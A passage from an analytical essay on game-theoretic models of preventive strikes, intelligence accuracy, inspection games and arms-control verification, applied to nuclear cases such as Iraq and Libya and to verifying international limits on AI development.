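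Both states gain from more accurate intelligence. With no intelligence, the threatener's payoff would be 0.45 and the builder's 0.43. Intelligence that is 90% accurate raises these payoffs by 0.43 and 0.16, respectively. Jelnov and colleagues point out that a builder might therefore want to improve its enemy's intelligence, for example by leaking information. The result depends on there being only one suspect and one decision. Baliga and colleagues showed that better detection can encourage attacks when there are several suspects, and in Bas and Coe's model, a threatener that expects better information next year may wait too long.

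### When an all-clear is not enough

The first row of the table shows a different kind of equilibrium. It arises when accuracy falls below

(1 − r1) / (1 − r1 + w1),

which is about 54% in the example. The builder now has a good chance of crossing undetected and does so more than half the time. The threatener attacks after every alarm, and it also attacks after some all-clears, since they are not reliable enough to rule out a crossing.

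In the example, the threatener attacks after some all-clears only when its intelligence is almost worthless. But the accuracy cut-off below which it does so rises as peace becomes less valuable to the builder. If w1 were 0.15 and r1 were 0.1, the cut-off would be 86%. If r1 is at least 1 − w1, the cut-off is no higher than 50% and the threatener never attacks after an all-clear, because the builder has more to lose by crossing and being caught than by passing up a safe chance to cross.

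### Opening the facilities

An innocent builder might avoid a mistaken attack by proving its innocence. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, the builder can open its facilities to a full inspection, which always reveals the truth and rules out an attack. But opening them may expose military secrets or make the regime look weak. For some builders, these harms are so serious that they would rather suffer an attack, and the threatener does not know whether it faces one of them.

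A builder that admits inspectors gets 0.6 minus the loss from inspection. With the payoffs used above, a builder that keeps them out gets 0.541 if intelligence is 70% accurate and 0.586 if it is 90% accurate. It therefore admits inspectors only if inspection lowers its payoff by less than 0.059 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. Better intelligence makes an innocent builder less willing to admit inspectors, because keeping them out is less risky.

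Refusing inspection can also lead to an attack when the intelligence is right. In the paper's example, the builder values peace little (w1 is 0.15 and r1 is 0.1) and intelligence is 80% accurate. There is a 10% chance that the builder can tolerate inspection, in which case it opens. A builder that cannot tolerate inspection crosses 82% of the time. The threatener therefore knows that a closed builder has probably crossed, and an all-clear lowers its estimate only to 53%. With r2 at 0.2 and w2 at 0.7, the threatener is indifferent about attacking at that estimate, and it attacks after 37.5% of all-clears. A builder that refuses inspection but has not crossed thus faces a 37.5% chance of attack even when the intelligence has correctly cleared it. Such attacks occur in about 5% of plays.

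The threatener's mistake here comes from a reasonable inference. Most builders of this kind that keep inspectors out are hiding something, and the threatener cannot tell which ones are not. A builder that valued peace more would cross the line less often, so its refusal to admit inspectors would be weaker evidence that it had crossed.

Some builders may want to be attacked. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, add a "provocateur", which prefers an unjustified attack to peace because the attack would win it sympathy and discredit the attacker. They give the Islamic State as one possible example, since it could have used a misguided strike, especially one that killed civilians, to recruit fighters and raise money.

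A provocateur that has not crossed keeps its facilities closed. If the threatener believes that it is probably facing an ordinary builder, and that an ordinary builder would open its facilities unless it had crossed, it takes closed facilities as strong evidence of a crossing. It may then attack after a correct all-clear, even if its intelligence is nearly perfect, and so give the provocateur the attack it wanted. In the 2017 model, by contrast, sufficiently accurate intelligence always prevents an attack after an all-clear.

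### Jamming the signal

Builders may also try to jam the threatener's intelligence. In the model by Ma and colleagues, the builder may have a technology that makes the signal no more informative than a coin toss. The builder knows whether it has this technology, but the threatener knows only the probability. A builder with the technology uses it only when crossing the line. A builder that stays below the line wants an accurate signal, because it will probably show that the builder has not crossed.

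The table applies their formulas to the earlier payoffs, with intelligence that is 90% accurate when nobody jams it.

| Chance that the builder can jam | Builder crosses | Attack after an alarm | Innocent builder attacked | Payoff of a builder that can jam | Payoff of a builder that cannot | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 46% | 4% | – | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 16% | 46% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
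| 50% | 19% | 85% | 7% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

When jamming is unlikely, a builder that can jam always crosses and does very well. Once the chance of jamming exceeds about 19%, the threatener attacks much more often, after 85% of alarms. Builders that cannot jam then never cross, but they still suffer more mistaken attacks. A builder that can jam also ends up slightly worse off than if jamming were known to be impossible. In an earlier version of the paper, Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2020) conclude that jamming always hurts the threatener and helps the builder only if the threatener thinks it unlikely.

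As suspicion grows that the builder can jam, builders that can jam and builders that cannot both cross less often. Crossings still become more common overall, because the builder is more likely to be one that can jam, and that kind crosses more often than the other. At a 50% chance of jamming, a builder that can jam crosses 39% of the time, and one that cannot jam never crosses.

Both states would gain if the builder could prove that it had given up jamming, but a promise alone is not credible. If the threatener believed the promise, it would go back to attacking after 46% of alarms, and a builder that had secretly kept its jammer could then cross and get 0.77 instead of 0.59.

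*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) found a similar effect in a model where jamming sometimes fails and both states know how often it works. In one example, a jammer that works half the time lowers the builder's average payoff from 0.25 to 0.206. The builder would then open its facilities to inspection at any cost up to 0.094, compared with 0.05 if it could not jam. Better jamming can therefore lead the builder to open its facilities, because it makes keeping them closed more dangerous.

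All this requires the builder to know how suspicious the threatener is. Ma and colleagues also consider a threatener that keeps its suspicion secret. In their example, a threatener that thinks jamming is 90% likely gets 0.735, while one that thinks it is 10% likely gets 0.611. The builder cannot tell which one it faces, so it cannot adjust its behavior to the more suspicious one.

### When the accuracy is secret

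Governments seldom tell their enemies how good their intelligence is. In *Attacking a nuclear facility*, Ma and Biran (2023) assume that only the threatener knows how accurate its intelligence is, and find that better intelligence then does not necessarily help the builder. In the original game, greater accuracy helps the builder because both states know about it and the threatener attacks less. A secret improvement doesn't change how often the builder crosses. It makes the threatener less likely to attack a builder that hasn't crossed, but also more likely to catch one that has.

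An example from Biran and colleagues shows how the second effect can dominate. The builder thinks the threatener's intelligence is equally likely to have any accuracy between 50% and 100%, values peace at only 0.3, and crosses two-thirds of the time. The threatener attacks after an alarm and holds back after an all-clear. Because the builder usually crosses, more accurate intelligence lowers its average payoff, from 0.34 if the true accuracy is 60% to 0.16 if it is 90%.

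In this version the threatener follows the signal if its intelligence is accurate enough and otherwise ignores it. It no longer acts at random, but the builder still cannot predict an attack because it does not know how accurate the threatener's intelligence is.

How a threatener with poor intelligence acts depends on how good the builder thinks that intelligence is. If the builder thinks it is good, it rarely crosses, so a threatener that knows its intelligence is poor dismisses even an alarm. If the builder thinks it is poor, it crosses often, and the same threatener may attack even after an all-clear. A builder can therefore benefit from overrating the threatener's intelligence. A builder that underrates good intelligence always does worse than if it had judged it correctly.

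### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq, which began on 20 March 2003, is the standard case of a mistaken attack. The United States suspected Iraq of developing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no such weapons and no consistent programs to make them.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, explain the invasion with the model from their *Known Unknowns*, in which there is always peace if a state can see perfectly whether its rival is arming. American leaders believed that a nuclear weapon would protect Saddam Hussein from attack, while the Gulf War of 1991 suggested that the United States would lose little by fighting a non-nuclear Iraq. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they worried more that Iraq might pass a bomb to terrorists, and they trusted their intelligence agencies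 less to detect threats in time. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to admit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but the inspections were inconclusive.

In the sabotage game from earlier sections, the threatener attacks a builder that seems to have stopped once its suspicion of a secret crossing exceeds 54%. If a shock raised L, the threatener's loss from the finished technology, from 80 to 400, that threshold would fall to 11% without any new evidence about the builder. Debs and Monteiro compare American policy to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treats an unlikely but disastrous event as if it were certain. In the model by Ma and colleagues, a 1% suspicion justifies an attack only if the threatener loses no more than about a hundredth as much by attacking an innocent builder as it gains by attacking a guilty one, and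 the losses from the Iraq war turned out to be far greater than that.

The same reasoning may explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons program. North Korea's conventional forces could inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies, so k was high. L was relatively low because the United States already had few options against North Korea and would lose less if North Korea acquired a bomb. Under those conditions, even proof of a crossing might not justify an attack.

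The political scientist David Lake argues that rational calculation cannot explain the Iraq war. States are always uncertain about one another and always unable to bind themselves, he says, so these problems cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq in particular. He blames cognitive biases and self-delusion. He says Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs and did not get the best information about the cost of a war, while Saddam failed to assess how determined the Americans were. Debs and Monteiro reply that even if uncertainty is constant, its severity varies, as does the cost of war relative to the danger it is meant to remove.

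The comparison with North Korea supports Debs and Monteiro's account of the choice of target, but it does little to answer Lake's complaint about how Washington handled the evidence. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government that exaggerates a 2% chance into a 20% chance will attack under the same conditions as one with good reason to believe 20%. The model explains what a government will do given its fears, but they accept that it cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so dangerous.

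Saddam's fear of exposing Iraq's weakness to Iran gave him one reason not to cooperate fully with the inspectors. Jelnov and colleagues add that proving he had no weapons would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world, and that he thought it might encourage Israel to attack. These reasons would make him a builder who would lose a lot by allowing inspection. But their model describes limited strikes on weapons facilities, and Saddam faced an invasion that overthrew him. His refusal makes sense in the model only if he expected to survive. They believe he did, citing strong evidence that even at the last moment he did not expect the United States to invade.

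### When doubt protects the builder

Ma and colleagues cite Saddam as a leader who disrupted American intelligence. He does not fit their model well, because in the model only a builder that has crossed wants to jam the signal, and Saddam had no weapons to hide. He seems to have wanted others to think he might have them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that he valued this ambiguity in dealing with Iran, Israel and audiences at home.

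In Baliga and Sjöström's (2008) model, as Jelnov and colleagues describe it, the strong state may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist. The opportunist wants to attack an unarmed opponent, but holds back if it thinks the opponent is armed and not crazy enough to give its weapons to terrorists. A weak state that refuses inspection may therefore deter the opportunist without paying for a weapon that might never work.

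Suppose the opportunist gains 1 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 3 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if it believes the chance that the other state is armed is below 25%. If 30% of weak states are armed and none admits inspectors, the opportunist attacks none of them, including the 70% that are unarmed. If the unarmed states admitted inspectors, it would attack them.

Ambiguity thus makes the weak state less likely to build a weapon in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because the state can get some of a weapon's protection without having one. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, ambiguity means less accurate intelligence, which never makes building less likely and often makes it more likely. The two models make opposite assumptions about whom the strong state wants to attack. A weapon deters Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist but gives Jelnov and colleagues' threatener its reason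 to attack, because an attack can still destroy the weapon.

Which assumption is right depends largely on how far the program has advanced. Jelnov and colleagues count a state as having the bomb if it is within a year or two of completing one, but a state at that stage usually cannot retaliate with the weapon it is trying to build, so doubt about its progress encourages an attack. Doubt can deter an attack once the state might have a finished weapon and a way to deliver it. A state that keeps its progress ambiguous must therefore persuade its enemies that it may already have finished, because they have a reason to strike if they believe it is only close.

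## Inspection games and agreed verification

A builder that has stopped can admit inspectors instead of leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites. In the models in the last section, a single full inspection is enough to show whether the builder has stopped. But real inspectors have a limited number of visits, and a builder that means to cheat can wait until they have gone. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control research in the 1960s, deal with this problem. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

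### One visit in three periods

In the basic game, the builder can violate an agreement once, in any of n periods, and the inspector can make m visits. If the builder commits a violation while the inspector is absent, the builder gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector is present, the builder loses b and the inspector gains b. The builder sees every visit and so knows how many remain, but the inspector learns of a violation only by being there when it happens.

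Let v(n, m) be the inspector's expected payoff with n periods and m visits left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives this payoff recursively from the payoffs of shorter games.

| This period | Builder complies | Builder violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
| Inspector stays away | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

If the inspector can visit in every remaining period, the builder complies and v is 0. If no visits are left, the builder violates safely and v is −1. If the inspector has some visits left but not enough for every period, both sides have to randomize, and the inspector visits with the probability u that makes complying and violating equally attractive to the builder.

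With three periods, one visit and b = 1, the calculation starts from the last two periods, with the visit still unused. If the inspector visits now with probability u, its expected payoff is −u when the builder complies now, because a visit now leaves the last period unguarded, and u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1 when the builder violates now. These are equal when u is 1/3, so v(2, 1) = −1/3. In the first of the three periods, the inspector expects −u − (1 − u)/3 if the builder complies and still expects 2u − 1 if the builder violates. These are equal when u is 1/4, so v(3, 1) = −1/2.

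At the start of the game, the inspector has a 1/4 chance of visiting in the first period, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. Equal chances would be worse for the inspector, because the visit would come before the last period with probability 2/3, and the builder could wait for it and then violate without risk. Even under the best schedule, the builder violates undetected with probability 5/8, is caught with probability 1/8 and never violates with probability 1/4.

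With one visit, the builder's expected gain is (n − 1) / (n + b). Over 12 periods with b = 1, that is 0.85, so a single visit a year does little against a builder that can act in any month. Extra visits help more than heavier penalties. In the three-period game, a second visit cuts the builder's expected gain from 0.5 to 0.14. To get the same result with one visit, the inspector would need a penalty 11 times the size of the prize.

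A builder may also need several violations, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material to get enough for a bomb. If it needs two, and the first is worthless alone, its expected gain in the three-period game falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best schedule stays the same however many violations the builder intends, if the penalty for each is proportional to its value. An inspector seldom knows what it has already missed, but under that condition it can still choose the best schedule.

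### Announcing the rule

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce in advance how often it will make random visits, but the builder cannot openly threaten to cheat because it has already promised to comply.

The announcement matters when even a caught violation is a loss for the inspector, because it means the agreement has failed. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an unseen violation and 0.5 from a caught one. Without an announcement, the inspector's expected loss in the three-period game is 0.8. If it announces the same visiting probabilities and commits to them, its expected loss falls to 0.5, while the builder's expected gain remains 0.5. The builder now complies while the visit is unused and violates only if the inspector has used it early, which happens half the time. At exactly these probabilities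 the builder is indifferent between complying and violating, but the inspector can make complying the better choice by visiting very slightly more often.

The inspector has to keep visiting a builder that it expects to find complying. If it were free to decide each time, it would skip the visit, and a builder that foresaw this would cheat. The inspector therefore has to commit to visits in a way the builder can check, such as by letting a public roulette wheel decide each period whether it goes.

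A treaty could fix the probability f that the inspector visits in each period, rather than the number of visits, so that the builder has no safe period after the last visit. The builder's expected payoff from violating is then (1 − f) − fb, and it complies throughout once f reaches 1 / (1 + b). If b = 1, the required probability is 1/2. Over three periods, this averages one and a half visits and prevents all cheating, whereas a fixed total of two visits does not if the builder can count them.

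### Mistakes and delays

The models so far assume that an inspector who is present always sees the truth. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey later published in a handbook of game theory, treats inspection more generally as a statistical test that the inspected party may be trying to defeat. Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a violation.

One of the survey's main applications is material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the material a plant should have with the amount they measure. Suppose the measurements have a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 kilograms, and a cheating builder takes 6 kilograms a month. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever at least 3 kilograms seem to be missing, they accuse an innocent builder in 6.7% of months and miss 6.7% of thefts. Raising the limit to 4 kilograms cuts false alarms to 2.3% but increases missed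 thefts to 16%.

*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when inspections continue indefinitely and future payoffs are discounted, both kinds of error can be captured by the average time until an alarm, first when the builder complies and then when it cheats. With the 4-kilogram limit, an innocent builder waits about 44 months for its first false alarm, and inspectors take an average of 1.2 months to catch a builder that steals every month. With the 3-kilogram limit, the figures are 15 months and 1.1 months. The stricter limit speeds up detection by only 0.1 months and roughly triples the rate of false alarms.

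Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a critical time, the longest interval within which inspectors must discover a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. If a builder can finish a weapon within three months, it can evade inspections that take place every four months on fixed dates by starting the day after one and finishing before the next. If inspectors instead visit each month with a probability of one in four, they average the same number of visits a year but have a 58% chance of arriving within the three months.

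### Committing to attack the innocent

Maschler's idea also applies to a threatener that acts on alarms from its own intelligence. In the earlier example with 90% accurate signals, a threatener that could not commit to a policy attacked after 46% of alarms, and the builder crossed the line 12% of the time. If the threatener can commit to attacking after slightly more than 46% of alarms, the builder does best by never crossing the line.

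| Signal accuracy | Builder crosses, no commitment | Threatener's payoff, no commitment | Innocent builder attacked, with commitment | Threatener's payoff, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 0.66 | 20% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.88 | 4.6% | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.4% | 1.00 |

At 70% accuracy, the threatener gains as much from commitment as from improving its intelligence to 90% accuracy. But the builder never crosses the line, so every alarm is false, and the threatener knows when it orders an attack that the builder has complied. In the example, each attack lowers the threatener's payoff from 1 to 0.4, so it would attack only if it faced a penalty of more than 0.6 for holding back. Few governments would arrange to penalize themselves for not attacking a country they knew had complied.

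A commitment to inspect is much easier to keep than a commitment to attack. Suppose the threatener responds to alarms by demanding inspections, and attacks only if the inspectors find a crossing or the builder refuses them. If an inspection lowers an innocent builder's payoff by 0.1, the threatener needs to inspect after about 45% of alarms to deter a crossing. It then inspects innocent builders in 4.5% of cases and never attacks them. The scheme fails if the inspection itself seriously harms the builder.

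### What inspectors learn besides the truth

In the sabotage game, a threatener spares a builder that has stopped only if prL, the expected loss that an attack would avert, is no greater than k, the threatener's loss from attacking. Inspections lower r, the chance of a secret crossing, but they may also raise p, the chance that an attack would succeed, because inspectors learn the layout of the sites they check. With p at 0.7 and r at 0.6, an attack averts an expected loss of 33.6, more than the k of 30, so the threatener attacks. If inspections lower r to 0.4, the averted loss falls to 22.4 and the threatener spares the builder. If the same inspections also raise p to 0.95, the averted loss is 30.4 and the threatener attacks.

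Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a theory of arms control on this problem. An agreement must be transparent enough to show that the builder is complying, but secure enough that the other side does not exploit what it learns. In their model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period. The values below are invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Worth of next period's payoffs relative to this period's | 0.9 |
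| Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | 0.3 |
| Cost of that work to the builder | 0.1 |
| Builder's future once it has the weapon | 8 |
| Threatener's and builder's futures if the threatener attacks a closed builder | 5 and 2 |

The whole future is worth 10, of which an attack destroys 3. Without a deal, the threatener attacks at once, because waiting would let the builder gain too much power. Under a deal, the builder stops, admits inspectors and receives a regular share. The inspectors detect secret work with probability τ per period. Their other observations shift the outcome of an attack by gτ in the threatener's favor, where g is the military value of complete openness.

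Security limits τ from above. A builder that expels the inspectors and starts work can expect 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2) − 0.1 = 3.32. A threatener that attacks next period, using what the inspectors have seen, can expect 0.9 × (5 + gτ). The deal has 9 to divide between them from next period on, so both can prefer it only if

3.32 + 4.5 + 0.9gτ ≤ 9, or gτ ≤ 1.31.

Transparency limits τ from below. The builder could cheat while the inspectors are still in the country. The threatener can offer it at most 3 more than it would get if attacked, so 3 is the most it can lose when the cheating comes to light, whether through inspection or because the work succeeds. Cheating does not pay if

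0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 3 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (6 + gτ) − 0.1, or τ ≥ 0.71 / (1.89 − 0.27g).

| Military value of openness, g | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | No limit | Possible |
| 1 | 44% | No limit | Possible |
| 2 | 53% | 66% | Possible |
| 3 | 66% | 44% | Impossible |

Once g exceeds about 2.3, no level of inspection satisfies both states, and they fight even though each would be better off under a deal that both kept. Coe and Vaynman prove that if g is zero, some agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. When monitoring is perfect and reveals only whether the builder is cheating, a threatener that catches it cheating is no worse off than it would have been without a deal.

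### Ships, missiles and palaces

States have reached arms agreements when compliance was easy to observe. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because reservists and airliners could quickly be converted to military use and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

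Better technology can also give inspectors the evidence they need without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

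Iraq found no such compromise. Verifying that it had given up its weapons meant searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the security service that both hid the weapons programs and protected him. Most of Iraq's obstruction took place at these sensitive sites. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether yielding to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

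This gives Saddam a more immediate reason to refuse inspections than wanting to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons, a motive Coe and Vaynman think postwar investigators overrated. It also fits the pattern of obstruction better, since a leader bluffing about weapons would have had no special reason to keep inspectors out of his bedrooms. Coe and Vaynman also claim that full inspections would have prevented the war if they had been safe for Saddam. That is less certain, because a government already working to remove him might have found another reason to continue.

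### What outsiders can see of an AI project

The chip factories and data centers behind an AI project are hard to hide, and a site's power lines and cooling equipment show roughly how much computing it can do. They don't show what the chips are computing, and a data center running a model for customers may look the same from above as one training a new model. Better algorithms and the abilities of unreleased models can't be seen from outside at all.

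The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has objected to MAIM on these grounds. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that rivals' AI work is hard to observe and that a sudden jump in capability could catch a state off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this makes conflict more likely, but reply that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without a deterrence policy. They also think outsiders can see more than the buildings, because most AI companies guard their information so loosely that a capable state could steal it. States would rely on spying at first, and could later add agreed measures such as checking the location of chips and inspecting data centers with the help of AI.

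The first part of this reply shows that Arnold's problem is not peculiar to MAIM, but not that a threat of sabotage can work despite it. A threatener that cannot tell a breakthrough from routine work will face false alarms and missed crossings, as with any poor signal. The second part depends on laboratories staying easy to steal from, so agreed verification would have to take over before the laboratories improved their security.

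Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about agreements to limit AI as such, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and recognizable plants, whereas civilian and military AI are closely intertwined and often work the same way. Verifying a limit would expose both military and commercial secrets to a rival. In the model above, inspection is necessary because AI is hard to observe from outside, and g is large because so many secrets are stored alongside the evidence.

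One proposed alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example with watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would have reasons to join, including higher prices from governments and the risk of losing access to profitable markets if they stayed out. These marks might help a state count a rival's autonomous weapons, but they would be much less useful for enforcing a red line at automated AI research, which a company can do on ordinary commercial computers with no military purpose.

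### Letting the chips report

The hardware itself could also provide the evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could confirm that the chip had followed an agreed rule without revealing the model or the data, much as the sensor at the missile plant identified only the banned missiles. In one version the processor would only report, and in another it would block forbidden computations.

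Each state would have to trust a device that its rival might have helped to design. Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint design in which engineers justify every choice to the other side. If that fails, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. They also propose that inspectors watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centers, and take apart about one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random.

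Sampling of this kind is good at exposing large-scale cheating. If inspecting a sampled chip always reveals tampering, inspectors have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised chips and a 99% chance of discovering a batch of 5,000. They have only a 0.1% chance of discovering a single compromised chip, which may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. A state could also collect ordinary chips made before the agreement in an unregistered data center, so the proposal still relies on intelligence agencies to look for secret sites.

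How quickly must all this detect cheating? Aarne and Petrie answer with a model of two states that have agreed to restrain their AI programs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If either cheats and the other finds out, both race. Let U be the value of winning the race, h the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and w the first cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, like the catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

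U(1 − h)w < 1.

If detection were instant, w would stay near one half, and a longer head start would raise it. In the last column of the table, each undetected month adds four percentage points to w, an assumption made for illustration.

| Value of winning, U | Chance of catastrophe, h | Highest w at which cheating does not pay | Longest tolerable delay in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 5 months |
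| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 6 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 6 months |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | None |

Aarne and Petrie regard the second row as reasonable and conclude that verification could plausibly be fast enough. That conclusion depends heavily on U. They accept that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U anywhere from 2 to 10. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, even instant detection fails once U exceeds about 2.2. If h is greater than 1 − 1/U, the agreement is stable however slow detection is. (The paper gives this limit as 1/U, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

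The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also makes the agreement look safer than it may be. If losing were worth 0.3, the highest tolerable w in the second row would fall from 74% to 68%, and the tolerable delay from six months to about four and a half. But the only punishment in the model is a race. If the other state could respond to cheating with successful sabotage, the cheater's chance of winning might fall below one half, and slower detection would be enough to deter cheating.

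A state that is well ahead may not want to sign. With U at 1.5, a state with an 80% chance of winning would sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17% or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.

The choice between chips that report forbidden work and chips that block it also affects what happens if an agreement fails. When chips only report, both states keep large stocks of unrestricted computing power and can respond quickly to cheating. This keeps w low, but the race that follows may be very fast. Chips that block forbidden work prevent most cheating from starting, but a state that secretly found a way around the block could race ahead while its rival's chips remained restricted.

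## The promise that restraint will be safe

Inspectors can confirm that a builder has stopped, but they cannot assure the builder that the threatener will then spare it. A builder that expects an attack whether or not it stops has no reason to stop. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that this is why some severe and believable threats fail. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible also weaken the credibility of its promise to spare a compliant target.

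Governments tend to neglect the promise that restraint will be safe. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) found about 13 times as many threats as promises of this kind in US national security strategies issued since 1987.

### How strength weakens a promise

In the simple game, making an attack less harmful to the threatener or more likely to succeed strengthens the threat but weakens the promise that restraint will be safe. Suppose moving bombers closer to the builder raised p, the attack's chance of success, to 0.9 and lowered k, the threatener's loss from attacking, to 20. The threatener would then attack even a builder that had stopped, unless something also lowered r, its estimate of the chance of a secret crossing, to below about 28%.

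Pauly gives further reasons why a state might punish a target that has complied. The state may never have meant to bargain, and may have used the talks to prepare an attack or to shift the blame for one. A sincere state may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so a target that meets one can still be punished over the others. South Africa's leaders, for example, refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed.

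A threatener may also be unable to control its partners. In the original example, an ally with the same fears but a cost of 10 instead of 30 would attack a builder that the threatener would spare. Finally, a concession can provoke an attack by revealing too much. If a builder admits to secret work and the threatener raises r from 30% to 60% as a result, the threatener will attack.

No promise is certain, so a builder that stops is gambling. Let s be its estimate of the chance that the threatener will attack anyway. Stopping is then worth −sd. If an attack is sure to follow a crossing, the builder stops when

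s ≤ 1 − [(1 − p)V − c] / d.

With the original values, this limit is 25%. If an attack caused 40 in harm instead of 20, the limit would rise to 62.5%, so a harsher threat makes a doubtful promise easier to accept. But if the military buildup that made the attack more harmful also raised the builder's estimate of s from 20% to 70%, that estimate would exceed the new limit and the builder would cross.

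### Libya's bargain

Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1970 and gave up in December 2003. Vice President Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced this decision five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Pauly gives more weight to the promise that restraint would be safe.

Until the late 1990s the United States wanted Qaddafi out of power, which left nothing to bargain over. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands. United Nations sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects the next year.

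Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi's son said his father suspected a trap in which he would give up his only deterrent and remain an outcast. The Americans and British kept Israel and the most hawkish American officials out of the talks. In October they seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, but confronted the Libyans in private instead of announcing the find. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had reassured his father. Libya also learned that its adversaries already knew most of what it would reveal by admitting to the program, and it let in a team of experts within two weeks.

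When Saddam's capture made Qaddafi hesitate, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the phone promising that London and Washington would respond well. Libya made its announcement soon after.

The invasion of Iraq clearly mattered, and Pauly accepts that it made Qaddafi more willing to gamble. But Libya kept importing nuclear equipment until late 2003, and when the danger seemed greatest it asked for more reassurance. This account relies heavily on American and British participants, because nobody knows what became of Libya's government records. Iran fits the theory less well, because it cut back its weapons work in 2003 even though Washington had made no effort to reassure it.

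In 2006 Britain promised in writing not to use force against Libya. Five years later, British and American aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Memoirs of the American deliberations suggest that the 2003 disarmament bargain hardly came up, because officials were debating how to prevent a massacre.

PRI (2011) reported that North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had used Libya's disarmament as "an invasion tactic". In 2018 an American official proposed Libya as a model for North Korea, and a North Korean official called the comparison absurd. When asked about the model, President Trump seemed to think it meant the 2011 war, according to the Arms Control Association's *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*.

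*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a state's power and reputation for restraint determine whether others believe its promises. A state with a poor reputation can still reach a bargain. Iran made a nuclear deal with the United States four years after Qaddafi's fall, but Washington abandoned the deal in 2018 and later attacked Iran during negotiations. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programs by threatening sanctions or force. Fifteen won some concession, though some of those concessions did not last.

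### When the builder makes the promise

A builder close to success may itself need to promise its rivals that it will not use its lead to dominate them. If they believed it, L would fall and they would have less reason to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convincingly make such a promise about AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. They think such an advantage may be impossible, but a rival that feared it might still attack.

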